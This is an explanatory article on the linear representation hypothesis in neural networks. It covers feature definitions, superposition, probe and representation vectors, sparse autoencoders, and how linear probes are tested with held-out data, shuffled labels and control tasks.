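# Formal properties of neural network representations and how to test them

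## What is a representation, and what is a feature?

A neural network turns each input into lists of numbers, one after another, and computes its output from the last list. The lists between the input and the output are the network's internal representations. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs, look for structure in these lists. For instance, they test whether some combination of the numbers tracks the language of a text, and whether later computation depends on that combination. The best-known proposal is the linear representation hypothesis, roughly the claim that networks represent properties of the input as directions in the space of these numbers.

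The name covers several claims of different strength. One is that a weighted sum of the numbers recovers a given property. A stronger one is that the whole list is a sum of contributions, one for each property present. Other claims concern how many properties fit into one list and whether single numbers in it mean anything by themselves. An experiment can support one of these claims without testing the others.

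### From text to activation vectors

Most of the evidence comes from transformers, the type of network behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a learned vector of d numbers for each. From then on it keeps one running vector per token, and every layer adds something to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write one layer as two additions:

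h′ = h + Attn(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

Here h stands for the vectors entering the layer. The attention part, Attn, moves information between positions, so the vector for a pronoun can receive information from the noun it stands for. The MLP part (multilayer perceptron, a small feed-forward network) works on each position separately. Since each layer only adds to the vectors, the vector at any depth equals the initial token vector plus all attention and MLP outputs so far. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. The equations leave out layer normalisation, which for any fixed input mostly amounts to multiplying the vector by one number.

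An activation vector is the list of numbers a network computes at one layer for one input x. It is a point in a space of d dimensions. Let f(x) stand for any such vector, the running vectors h included. The residual stream supplies one kind of activation vector, and the inside of the MLP supplies another. In the original transformer design the MLP computes

MLP(h) = W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

and each row of W₁ belongs to one neuron. The neuron multiplies the entries of h by its own weights, sums the products and adds a constant. It then applies the function σ, originally a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The result is a single number, the neuron's activation. A column of W₂, multiplied by that number, goes back into the residual stream. There are usually many more neurons in a layer than dimensions in the stream.

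The neuron's sum of products is an inner product. When a direction has length 1, its inner product with an activation vector measures how far the activation vector extends along it. For example, the inner product of the activation vector (2, 1, 0) and the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0 = 2. Adding 3 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) to the activations raises the inner product from 2 to 5. Adding any multiple of (−0.8, 0.6, 0) leaves it at 2, because that vector is at a right angle to the direction. Adding (1, 0, 0), which is neither parallel nor perpendicular to the direction, raises it by 0.6, even if the person adding it intended to change something else. The model also uses inner products in its output step, where it scores each possible next token by the inner product of the final activation vector with a vector for that token.

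If we rotated every vector in the residual stream and undid the rotation in the weights that take the stream as input, the model would behave identically. So there is no reason to expect the 17th number in the stream to mean anything. The ReLU breaks this symmetry inside the MLP because it acts on each neuron's number separately. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, describes spaces like that of the MLP's neurons as having a privileged basis. A privileged basis makes it sensible to ask what a single neuron means, though the neuron may still mean several unrelated things.

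### What counts as a feature

Interpretability researchers say that a model "has a feature" for Arabic text or the Golden Gate Bridge, but the word is used in two senses. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that "feature" sometimes means a thing inside the network, such as a neuron or a direction, and sometimes a property of the input. Philosophers of mind call the first the vehicle of a representation and the second its content, a distinction that the interpretability literature mostly doesn't make. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a geometric structure in activation space. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, use the word for any concept or relation in an input that researchers try to measure or manipulate. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*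 (2026) finds it applied to neurons, directions and components of circuits, which are subnetworks that produce a particular behaviour.

The content sense of "feature" is more useful for stating testable claims. In this sense, a feature is a property of the input, written as a function zᵢ(x) whose value measures the property. The value is 1 or 0 for "this text is in French" and a number of degrees for the latitude of a city. The feature's representation is whatever carries that value inside the network. This distinction lets us ask whether the network represents French separately from whether it does so with a single direction.

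Which functions qualify is much harder to say. Elhage and colleagues went through three candidate definitions and were not fully satisfied with any:

- Every function of the input could count. But then "cat plus car" is as good a feature as "cat", although it looks like a mixture of two.
- Only properties that humans understand could count. That shuts out anything a network picks up before people do, such as a chemical structure that AlphaFold, the protein-folding system, might turn out to rely on.
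- A feature could be a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They wrote the paper with this one in mind, while admitting that it is slightly circular.

Smith (2024), in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, objects that the third definition assumes the world comes in such units. It is unclear, for example, whether "dog" is a simple concept or a bundle of breeds, and whether "greyhound" gets its own feature. Smith also describes a model that represents coloured shapes, with three colours and three shapes. The model may have six features, one for each colour and one for each shape, but a researcher with a large enough catalogue could also list all nine combinations. A model may also have internal variables that match no property of the input, like the counter in a program's loop, and these would be hard to understand by studying only the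 texts that activate them.

Researchers can use the same name for different features. Lee and colleagues give the example of gender, which one group studied through word pairs such as "king" and "queen", and another through gender bias in sentences about nurses. These are different functions of different inputs, so a result about one does not carry over to the other.

These problems only slightly weaken a claim about one named feature, because the experimenter can write down zᵢ, label some inputs and run the test. They weaken claims about all features, or about the number of features, much more, since the model with coloured shapes has six or nine features depending on who counts them. Williams and colleagues doubt that a network has one true decomposition, and would judge a decomposition by how well it supports prediction and intervention for a given purpose. On that view, we can't say how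 many features a layer holds until we specify what the count is for.

### Probes, steering vectors and sparse autoencoders

*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) uses a definition of representation from the philosopher Timo Freiesleben. Under this definition, a part of a model represents a concept if the part activates when the concept occurs in the input, and if manipulating the part changes the role that the concept plays in the prediction. Researchers have a standard tool for testing each condition.

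To build a linear probe, researchers collect activation vectors for inputs with known labels and fit a vector whose inner product with the activations predicts the label. To intervene, they add a steering vector to the activations while the model runs and check whether the output shifts as predicted, for example towards more positive sentiment.

Unlike both of these tools, a sparse autoencoder doesn't require someone to choose the feature beforehand. It is a small network that learns a large dictionary of vectors and approximates each activation vector as a weighted sum of a few of them. Training penalises reconstruction error and large coefficients, and the second penalty drives most coefficients to zero. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) used a sparse autoencoder to extract many interpretable features from a one-layer transformer.

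Sparsity means that only a few of the features are active on any one input. For example, few sentences mention the Golden Gate Bridge. Superposition means that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. Only two directions in a plane can be at right angles to each other, but three features can share the plane if their directions are 120 degrees apart. When one feature is active with strength 1, the reading along its direction is 1 and the readings along the other two are −0.5, which a ReLU in the next layer turns into zero. When two features are active together at that strength, each has a reading of 0.5 instead of 1. This error is called interference, and it occurs less often when features are sparser. The example doesn't show that large language models work this way, which Barez and colleagues still treat as a hypothesis.

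### From word analogies to a hypothesis

The idea that directions carry meaning became famous through word vectors. *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations* (Mikolov, Yih and Zweig, 2013) examined the word vectors learned by a recurrent language model, an older design that processes text one word at a time. Pairs of words in the same relation differed by roughly the same vector. For example, "apple" minus "apples" is close to "car" minus "cars", and "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is very close to "queen".

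To test this, they answered questions of the form "a is to b as c is to what?" by computing b − a + c and choosing the word whose vector had the highest cosine similarity with the result (the inner product after scaling both vectors to length 1). On 8,000 grammatical questions, such as "see is to saw as return is to what?", their best vectors gave the right word 39.6% of the time. Guessing would have scored a small fraction of a percent, so the regularity is real, but the method failed on most questions.

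Later vectors did far better, but not on every test. GloVe, a 2014 method for learning word vectors, had a reported accuracy of 75% on the Google analogy test, the usual benchmark. In *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings*, Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka (2016) trained their own GloVe vectors and got 80.4% on that test, but 28.5% on the Bigger Analogy Test Set (BATS), which they had built to be more balanced.

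Much of the drop comes from the mix of questions. Pairs of capitals and countries made up 56.72% of the semantic questions in the Google test, so high accuracy on that one relation raised the average. BATS covers 40 relations with 50 word pairs each, divided evenly among inflection, word formation, dictionary relations such as synonymy, and world knowledge. A follow-up paper, *Word Embeddings, Analogies, and Machine Learning* (Drozd, Gladkova and Matsuoka, 2016), reports that GloVe reached 59.9% on inflection but only about 10% on word formation and on dictionary relations.

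The scores also depend on a convention that excludes the three words of the question as answers. Drozd and colleagues cite Tal Linzen's finding that accuracy drops to about zero without this rule. For plurals, taking the nearest neighbour of the word c gives the right answer 70% of the time, so some of the apparent success of vector arithmetic came from the answer already being close to c.

Yet vectors with a low score may still contain the information. Drozd and colleagues also tried two other methods. One averages the offset over many example pairs. The other combines similarity to the word c with a classifier for the right class of answers ("words that end in -ness", for example). Skip-Gram, another kind of word vector, had the following accuracies on BATS.

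| Type of relation | Offset from one pair | Average offset | Classifier and similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection (student, students) | 61.0% | 69.8% | 87.2% |
| Word formation (able, unable) | 11.2% | 15.2% | 45.6% |
| World knowledge (Athens, Greece) | 26.5% | 34.6% | 43.6% |
| Dictionary relations (sofa, couch) | 9.1% | 9.6% | 15.4% |

The classifier is a logistic regression, a linear probe that computes one inner product and turns it into a probability. The row for word formation shows that this inner product helps to find the right words in many cases where adding a fixed vector misses them, even after averaging has removed much of the noise from single pairs. This result from 2016 already showed, in a setting much simpler than a transformer, that being able to read a property off a vector doesn't guarantee being able to write it in by addition.

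Elhage and colleagues extended the idea from word vectors to neural networks in general. They described features as directions in activation space and argued that this is the natural format for a network, because linear functions make up most of its computation and a neuron in the next layer can detect a linearly represented feature in a single step. Their experiments used small networks and artificial data, but the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" spread well beyond that setting. Using Google Scholar searches, Lee and colleagues counted 11 new papers that used the phrase in 2023, 149 in 2024 and 447 in 2025.

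### Why the exact property matters

According to Lee and colleagues, a substantial fraction of those papers assume the hypothesis rather than test it, using it to justify a probe, a steering vector or a sparse autoencoder. But these tools rely on different assumptions. A probe requires that the feature be readable with one inner product, within some tolerable error. Steering requires that later layers respond to the added vector in much the same way whatever else is in the text. A sparse autoencoder requires the most, because it treats the whole activation vector, not just one feature of interest, as a sum of a few fixed vectors.

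Chris Olah, a co-author of the 2022 paper, conceded in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that its founding definition had conflated two claims. The first is that features are one-dimensional. The second is that they are linear in the mathematical sense, meaning that they combine by addition and grow stronger by scaling. Olah considers the second claim much deeper. Most interpretability methods can adapt if some features need several dimensions, but if features did not add and scale this way, basic questions would reopen, such as how to interpret a network's weights.

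Lee and colleagues make another distinction, between forming a representation and using it. A probe can show that sentiment is readable at layer 12, but later layers may not use the direction it found. Sparse autoencoder results can also be misread. Barez and colleagues note that sparse autoencoders can recover interpretable features even without superposition. A long list of such features therefore does not establish that a layer holds more features than it has dimensions.

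## Which properties can a representation have, and which imply which?

Suppose a layer turns each input x into an activation vector f(x) with d entries, and a researcher has written down m features, z₁(x) to zₘ(x). The table gives conditions for ten properties from the literature on linear representations. In it, ε is the largest error the researcher will accept, S is the set of inputs under study, and ⟨b, v⟩ is the inner product of b and v.

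| Property | Condition |
|---|---|
| Decodable by some function | There is a function g such that g(f(x)) differs from zᵢ(x) by less than ε for every x in S |
| Linearly accessible | There is a vector bᵢ such that ⟨bᵢ, f(x)⟩ differs from zᵢ(x) by less than ε for every x in S |
| Linearly represented | f(x) = z₁(x)a₁ + … + zₘ(x)aₘ, or f(x) = Az(x) for short, where a₁ to aₘ are fixed vectors |
| Additive and scaling | Features that occur together add their contributions, and a more intense feature contributes the same vector times a larger number |
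| Causally used | Changing the feature's representation changes the output as a change in the feature itself would |
| One-dimensional | One number times one fixed vector gives the feature's whole contribution |
| Sparse | At most k of the m values zᵢ(x) differ from zero for any x |
| In superposition | m is larger than d, and the features are still decodable |
| Atomic | The features belong to the only efficient sparse dictionary that describes the layer |
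| Aligned with neurons | Each feature has its own neuron, whose activation is zᵢ(x) times a non-zero constant |

The conditions for decodability, linear accessibility and linear representation follow Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*.

Some of these properties imply others, but they can't all be ranked in a single order from weakest to strongest. Linear accessibility implies decodability, because an inner product is a function. Alignment with neurons implies linear accessibility, because a probe can pick out one neuron and rescale it. Linear representation implies addition and scaling. Atomic features are linearly represented, sparse and decodable by definition. For most other pairs, very small examples show that one property can hold without the other.

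### Reading a feature and building the vector

Decodability by some function is a weak property. If no two inputs in S produce the same activation vector, a large enough lookup table can recover every feature exactly, including whether the number of letters in the text is prime. Decodability therefore shows only that the activations at this layer still contain the information. Linear accessibility is a stronger property, and it matters because a neuron in the next layer, like a linear probe, starts by computing an inner product.

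Every layer satisfies f(x) = Az(x) if we let the features be the d entries of f(x) and let each aᵢ point along one axis. The equation therefore constrains the representation only if a researcher names the features in advance or adds another condition, such as sparsity.

For a fixed set of features, linear accessibility does not imply linear representation. In a 2023 note on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, Chris Olah describes a code with one neuron for each pair of a colour and a shape, so three colours and three shapes need nine neurons. The sum of the three neurons for red shapes gives the exact value of "red", so red is linearly accessible. But the code does not represent colour and shape linearly. In a linear representation, "red circle" plus "blue square" would equal "red square" plus "blue circle", since both sums contain the same colours and shapes. In this code the two sums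 activate different neurons, so no single vector turns red into blue for every shape. If the researcher instead treats the nine combinations as the features, the same layer represents them linearly, with each feature aligned with one neuron.

In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, Olah proposed to call a representation linear if its features add and scale, whatever their dimension. For example, a linear representation could place the days of the week on a circle. Their contribution would have to add to those of other features, and a fainter "Tuesday" would have to be a shorter vector in the Tuesday direction, so the whole circle would shrink to a point as the feature faded. Olah considered a third criterion, that a linear function can recover a feature's intensity up to some noise, but was not confident that it belonged in the definition.

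### Representation vectors and probe vectors

Under linear representation, a feature has a representation vector aᵢ, which it adds to the activations. Under linear accessibility it has a probe vector bᵢ, which recovers its value. Garg and colleagues illustrate the difference with the features "cat" and "happy". Numbers that fit their picture are:

a_cat = (1, 0), a_happy = (1, 1)

b_cat = (1, −1), b_happy = (0, 1)

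A text with a cat value of 2 and a happy value of 3 has the activation vector 2 × (1, 0) + 3 × (1, 1) = (5, 3). The cat probe gives 5 − 3 = 2 and the happy probe gives 3. Both probes are exactly right for this and any other pair of values, even though the two representation vectors are 45 degrees apart. It is enough that each probe is perpendicular to the other concept's representation.

Now suppose someone wants to make the text more about cats. Adding a_cat gives (6, 3), which raises the cat reading by 1 and leaves the happy reading unchanged. Adding b_cat gives (6, 2), which raises the cat reading by 2 but lowers the happy reading by 1. So a perfect probe can be a poor steering vector. In an appendix, Lee and colleagues use one vector v for both reading and steering, so adding αv changes the reading along v by α‖v‖². This formula correctly gives the rise of 2 in the cat reading, since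 b_cat has squared length 2, but it doesn't cover the change in the happy reading.

In general, if f(x) = Az(x), the reading for feature i is

⟨bᵢ, f(x)⟩ = zᵢ(x)⟨bᵢ, aᵢ⟩ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ zⱼ(x)⟨bᵢ, aⱼ⟩

The sum over the other features is the interference. To keep the error small, ⟨bᵢ, aᵢ⟩ must be close to 1 and the interference close to 0. The formula does not directly require the representation vectors to be perpendicular to one another.

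Garg and colleagues illustrate the extent of this freedom using vectors cᵢ, a\* and b\* of length 1, all nearly perpendicular to one another. They set the representation vectors to aᵢ = cᵢ + λa\* and the probe vectors to bᵢ = cᵢ + λb\*. With λ = 3, any two representation vectors have a cosine similarity of about 0.9, while a feature's own representation and probe vectors have a cosine similarity of only about 0.1. All features can still be read with small error if the layer has enough dimensions, because the probes barely respond to the shared component a\*. This construction relies on representation and probe vectors about three times as long as the cᵢ. If they all have length 1 instead, then as the allowed error shrinks, each feature's two vectors must coincide and the vectors of different features must become perpendicular.

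If a feature is both linearly represented and linearly accessible, it has two directions, and there is no reason to expect them to match. A sparse autoencoder has separate weights for the two, with one set for rebuilding the activation vector and another for computing the feature's value. Researchers have wondered which set contains the feature's true direction, but that question assumes there is only one.

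### Three features in a plane

Conversely, a feature can be linearly represented but not linearly accessible, but only if at least one representation vector is a weighted sum of the others. There is always such a vector when there are more features than dimensions. The earlier example has three representation vectors of length 1 in a plane, 120 degrees apart. Suppose that at most one feature is active at a time, with strength 1.

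If each feature's probe vector equals its representation vector, a ReLU sets the readings of −0.5 for the absent features to zero, so a very simple function can decode all three features exactly.

If three feature vectors lie in a plane, no choice of probe vectors makes the features linearly accessible with a worst error below 1/3. Let the entry in row i and column j of a 3 × 3 matrix be ⟨bᵢ, aⱼ⟩, the reading for feature i when feature j is active. The ideal readings form the identity matrix. If every entry were less than 1/3 away from its ideal value, each diagonal entry would exceed 2/3, and the absolute values of the other two entries in its row would sum to less than 2/3. The matrix would then be strictly diagonally dominant, and therefore invertible. But the feature vectors lie in a plane, so the matrix has rank at most 2 and cannot be invertible. For unit feature vectors 120 degrees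 apart, probe vectors of length 2/3 in the same directions reach the bound, with readings of 2/3 and −1/3.

This bound depends on whether a linear readout can include an added constant. Adding 1/3 to each of those readings makes them 1 and 0, which leaves no error if exactly one feature is active on every input. If sometimes no feature is active, the smallest worst-case error with an added constant is 1/6.

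What a linear probe can do also depends on whether it must recover a feature's value or only detect whether the feature is present. A threshold of 0.5 on the original readings separates "present" from "absent" in every case, so a linear classifier would have 100% accuracy even though no single inner product recovers the features' values to within less than 1/3. Lee and colleagues list this as a distinct property, linear separability. For features that are only present or absent, Garg and colleagues prove that adding a constant and an increasing activation function to a probe does not let it separate anything that a threshold on an inner product could not. The ReLU in the triangle makes the recovered values more accurate but does not improve the classification.

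Linear representation without sparsity does not even guarantee decodability. When all three features are active, their vectors cancel and the activation vector is the same as when none is active, so no function can tell the two cases apart. When at most two features are active, each combination has its own point in the plane, although the simple ReLU readout already makes errors. This is why Garg and colleagues treat the number of active features, k, as a central quantity when they ask how many dimensions a layer needs.

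### Sparsity, superposition and neurons

Sparsity and superposition often appear together, but neither implies the other. For example, two rarely active features on perpendicular axes are sparse but not in superposition.

For superposition without sparsity, consider three features that count the adults, the children and the people in a text. All three are often above zero, but the number of people is always the sum of the other two. Let their representation vectors have length √(2/3) and point at 0, 120 and 60 degrees respectively, and use the same vectors as probes. The reading for adults is then

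⅔ × adults − ⅓ × children + ⅓ × people

For a text with two adults and one child, the formula gives 4/3 − 1/3 + 1 = 2, which is correct. The formula is exact for every text, so two dimensions hold three linearly accessible features. The feature's own vector supplies two thirds of the signal, and the interference supplies the remaining third.

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues call this constructive interference in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026). They found it in small networks trained on which words occur together in Wikipedia text, where "December" can help reconstruct "Christmas". They distinguish linear superposition, in which a linear decoder recovers a feature well enough, from non-linear superposition, in which only a non-linear decoder does. The triangle is an example of non-linear superposition if inputs with no active feature also occur and the error limit is strict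 enough.

Prieto and colleagues define interference slightly differently from Garg and colleagues, using the inner products of the representation vectors with one another. The two definitions are equivalent if the model also reads features with those vectors. They aren't equivalent in the cat example, where the two representation vectors have an inner product of 1 but neither feature disturbs the reading of the other.

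Superposition is also distinct from polysemanticity, the property of a neuron that responds to several unrelated features. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the Alignment Forum, notes that if a layer has more features than neurons, some neurons must correspond to more than one feature. But finding polysemantic neurons does not establish superposition. In a layer with two neurons, features with the representation vectors (2, 1) and (1, 2) each activate both neurons, yet there are no more features than dimensions, and linear probes recover both features exactly.

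### What makes a feature multi-dimensional or atomic

Any two unrelated features can be combined and called one two-dimensional feature. To exclude such cases, *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) defines a feature as reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into two parts that are either statistically independent or never active together. Its example of independent parts is the latitude and longitude of places. Dog breeds, with a separate direction for each breed, are an example of parts that are never active together. A feature that cannot be split in either way is irreducible.

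Points spread evenly around a circle form an irreducible feature, because knowing one coordinate always narrows down the other. Reducibility depends on the data as well as on the network. If a dataset contained only towns on the coast of a round island, their latitudes and longitudes would form a circle and count as one irreducible feature. Real activations rarely meet the conditions for reducibility exactly, so Engels and colleagues also define scores for how close a feature is to being reducible. One score is the smallest mutual information (a measure of statistical dependence) between the feature's two parts over all rotations.

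They use this definition to restate the superposition hypothesis. In the original version, the activation vector is a sum of many sparse one-dimensional features along nearly perpendicular vectors. In their version, it is a sum of sparse, irreducible features, each in its own low-dimensional subspace, and the subspaces are nearly perpendicular. Both versions treat the activation vector as a sum, so a circular feature is evidence against one-dimensionality but not, by itself, against additive structure.

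Atomic features require the longest definition. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, consider dictionaries of m vectors of length 1, with a rule that gives each input at most k positive coefficients and sets the rest to zero. They call k the description length. They also require that, for some fixed γ > 0,

‖Bv‖ ≥ γ‖v‖ for every v with at most 2k non-zero entries,

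where the columns of B are the dictionary's vectors. The difference between two combinations of k vectors involves up to 2k of them, so this condition ensures that two different combinations never produce the same sum.

Now suppose that a dictionary of size M and description length K describes the layer exactly. A rival dictionary is efficient if it meets any one of these conditions:

- its size and description length are the same;
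- its description length is smaller than K;
- its size is smaller than M and its description length is below 2K.

The inputs must also vary enough that every set of K features occurs together, with strengths that don't all fit into a finite number of lower-dimensional slices. Peng and colleagues prove that under these conditions the only efficient dictionary that describes the layer exactly is the original one, up to the order of its entries. They call its features atomic.

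The definition requires that some function can recover the coefficients, but that function need not be an inner product. For example, if only one of the three features at 120 degrees occurs at a time, they satisfy all the conditions with M = 3 and K = 1, so they are atomic, but their linear readouts still have a worst error of at least 1/3.

### Being readable and being used

None of the properties so far concerns what later layers do. Suppose the next layer in the cat example contains a single neuron with the weights (0, 1), so it responds to happiness but not to cats. Both features are linearly represented and linearly accessible, but the model uses only the happiness feature.

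Adding the probe vector b_cat lowers the happy reading by 1, which changes the neuron's activation. A researcher who thinks of b_cat as "the cat direction" would wrongly conclude that the model uses the cat feature. Adding a_cat leaves the activation unchanged, which shows that the neuron doesn't use the cat feature. Because a change in the output is not enough to show causal use, a researcher must say which vector they are adding and predict how the output should change.

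Use does not imply linear accessibility either. In the triangle, a next layer with ReLU neurons can use all three features without error, although no single inner product recovers their values well. Use does imply that the activation vector carries some information about the feature, since later layers can respond only to differences in that vector.

### Competing versions of the hypothesis

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations count as the same. In the cat example, multiplying every activation vector by an invertible matrix that leaves (1, 0) in place and sends (1, 1) to (0, 1) makes the two representation vectors perpendicular, and suitably adjusted probes still recover both features exactly. Any invertible matrix preserves linear accessibility and f(x) = Az(x), but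 generally only rotations and reflections preserve angles, and most rotations destroy alignment with neurons. Orthogonality therefore depends on the choice of coordinates in a way that linear accessibility does not.

Other disagreements concern how many features the hypothesis covers. In *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Smith distinguishes a weak version, in which linear directions represent "some or many" of the features a network uses, from a strong version, in which they represent "all (or the vast majority of)" these features. Smith regards the weak version as well supported and the strong one as much more speculative. Lee and colleagues restate the strong version with a plain "all", which makes it easier to refute. A single feature that a network uses but doesn't represent as a direction would disprove their version without disproving a claim about the vast majority of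 features.

The weak version is almost impossible to refute. One good example makes it true, and its defenders can answer any counterexample by saying that the feature wasn't one of the "some". To disprove it, researchers would have to check every feature in every network, and new networks keep appearing. The weak version also doesn't help predict whether the next feature tested will be linear. Lee and colleagues cite work on the language models GPT-J and OLMo 7B in which the relation between a country and its capital had a linear form, but the relation between a company and its CEO did not. Both results are compatible with the weak hypothesis.

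Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, instead distinguish three things that "linear" can mean for a concept with contrasting word pairs, such as "king" and "queen":

- Subspace: the differences between the paired words all point in the same direction.
- Measurement: a linear probe can measure the concept.
- Intervention: adding a vector changes the concept in the output.

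For the last layer, the link to measurement takes one step. Let h(x) be the final activation vector and u(y) the vector with which the model scores the token y. The model turns scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by a common total. That total cancels in a ratio, which leaves

log [P(queen | x) / P(king | x)] = ⟨h(x), u(queen) − u(king)⟩

So the difference between the two output vectors is a probe vector for the relative odds of the two words. Intervention uses a vector in the space of h(x), and Park and colleagues connect the probe and intervention vectors by choosing a special inner product. Lee and colleagues point out that the derivation applies only to the last layer, while much of the experimental evidence comes from intermediate layers. The derivation also needs contrasting pairs, and some concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, have no obvious opposite.

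Garg and colleagues don't need such pairs, and their split between representation and accessibility applies to any layer. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, instead combine several properties in one definition. They define the activation vector as a combination of nearly perpendicular vectors that far outnumber the dimensions, with only a few active at once. They argue that linear readouts of so many features require nearly perpendicular vectors. The construction with the shared component a\* shows that this holds only if the lengths of the representation and probe vectors are restricted. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) still uses a similar definition and cites theirs.

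As the small examples show, whether a representation has a property can depend on the definition used. In the table, the features of the nine-neuron code are the three colours and three shapes.

| Definition | Cat and happy | Three features at 120° | Nine-neuron code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear representation, f(x) = Az(x) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Linear accessibility, error below 0.1 | Yes | No | Yes |
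| Many more features than dimensions, nearly perpendicular and sparse | No | No | No |
| A linear classifier with a threshold detects each feature | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Lee and colleagues propose replacing the general hypothesis with separate claims, each about a model M, a location l in it, a feature f and a distribution D of inputs. The researcher also chooses a measure of loss and a tolerance ε. Their definition has two parts, formation and use. The model represents f linearly at l if some matrix W and constant b make the average loss of W·emb(x) + b at most ε over D, where emb(x) is the activation vector. The model uses this representation if an intervention on it, specified by the researcher, produces the corresponding change in the output.

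For example, a claim about formation might be that a linear readout at layer 15 of a certain model classifies the sentiment of English film reviews with an error rate of at most 5%. A test can show this claim to be false, and changing the feature or the layer afterwards would make it a different claim. Even if it is true, it might not hold for another model or for reviews in French.

Because the definition averages the loss, it can be too lenient for rare features. If a feature occurs in one text out of a thousand, a readout that always outputs "absent" is wrong only 0.1% of the time and passes with a tolerance of 1%. Researchers can avoid this with a balanced set of inputs or a loss that gives more weight to missed cases, but the definition doesn't require either. The definition also treats a form of linear accessibility as linear representation. The nine-neuron code satisfies it for every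 colour and shape, although its colours and shapes don't add.

A claim about one feature also can't establish how the whole vector decomposes, which is something the use of a sparse autoencoder presupposes. Establishing that requires a claim about all the features of a layer together, and such a claim can be easier to refute than the weak hypothesis. For example, Peng and colleagues assume that an exact sparse dictionary exists and deduce that sparse autoencoders trained on different data will share many features, which an experiment can contradict.

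## When does a linear probe show that a feature is linearly readable?

Before training a probe, a researcher fixes the four things that Lee and colleagues ask for: the model, the layer, the feature and the inputs. For grammaticality, the model might be Llama-3.1-8B, the feature a label that is 1 for grammatical sentences and 0 for the rest, and the inputs a list of English sentences. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026), the researchers run each sentence through the model and keep the activation vector hᵢ at the last token, the only position that can receive information from the whole sentence. They then look for the vector w and the constant b that minimise

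−(1/N) Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | hᵢ) + α‖w‖²

where p(1 | h) = 1 / (1 + exp(−⟨w, h⟩ − b)) is the probability that the probe gives to the label 1. The first part falls as the probe gives more probability to the correct labels yᵢ. The second part penalises long vectors w, which makes it harder for the probe to fit accidents of the N training sentences. A separate set of sentences determines α.

For a numerical feature, such as the latitude of a city, researchers use linear regression instead. The usual score is R², the share of the feature's variance that the probe predicts. R² is 1 for a perfect probe and 0 for one that always guesses the average.

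A high score on the training data is weak evidence that a feature is linearly readable. In a layer with 4,096 dimensions, a linear classifier can reproduce any labels on 4,097 examples, unless their activation vectors all lie on one hyperplane. So researchers test the probe on examples that were left out of its training data.

Even unseen test examples can be too similar to the training data. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) reports that probes trained to predict language learners' proficiency from a model's activations on their essays did not carry over from one collection of essays to another. A collection may have its own topics and graders, and a probe that relies on them will still do well on unseen essays from the same collection. After such a failure, the claim that proficiency is linearly readable can still hold for the first collection,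 but it shouldn't be made about essays in general.

### What could the probe have learned without the representation?

A probe for a rare feature can score well by always answering "absent". To catch this, researchers shuffle the labels and train the same kind of probe again. The shuffled labels have no connection to the texts, so any accuracy that remains comes from the balance of the labels or from a mistake in the procedure, such as test examples leaking into the training data. *Refit the Probe* (2026) reports this test for small networks that track whether a count is odd or even. Probes trained on the real labels were right at least 99.97% of the time, while probes trained on shuffled labels averaged between 49.8% and 50.2%.

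Shuffling the labels does not reveal whether a probe has memorised each word's label. If the feature is part of speech, for example, a probe can learn from the training data that "cat" and other words are nearly always nouns. It can then do well on new sentences even if the model does not represent nouns as a category. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested for this by giving every word in the vocabulary a random tag from the same 45 part-of-speech tags. Each word kept its tag across sentences, so "cat" might count as a verb everywhere. A probe can do well on this control task only by recognising each word and remembering its tag. They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

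They tested this on ELMo, a language model from 2018. An MLP probe is a small neural network, here with one hidden layer.

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the large MLP could have got most of its accuracy by memorising. The linear probe memorised less, though its 71.2% accuracy on random tags still required a lot of memorising. Selectivity can also change the ranking of layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that this is because a word's identity is easier to read from the first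 layer.

Control tasks are supposed to measure what the probe can do by itself, but a probe can only look up a word's random tag if the activation vector identifies the word. For example, in *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that works by prompting the model reached 74.48% on a control task. This made it look like the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests pointed to the opposite conclusion. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object that control tasks don't resemble language. "Love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but in a control task it always has the same tag, so the ideal solution is pure memorisation. Low selectivity is therefore a reason to distrust a probe's accuracy, but it doesn't show that the feature is missing.

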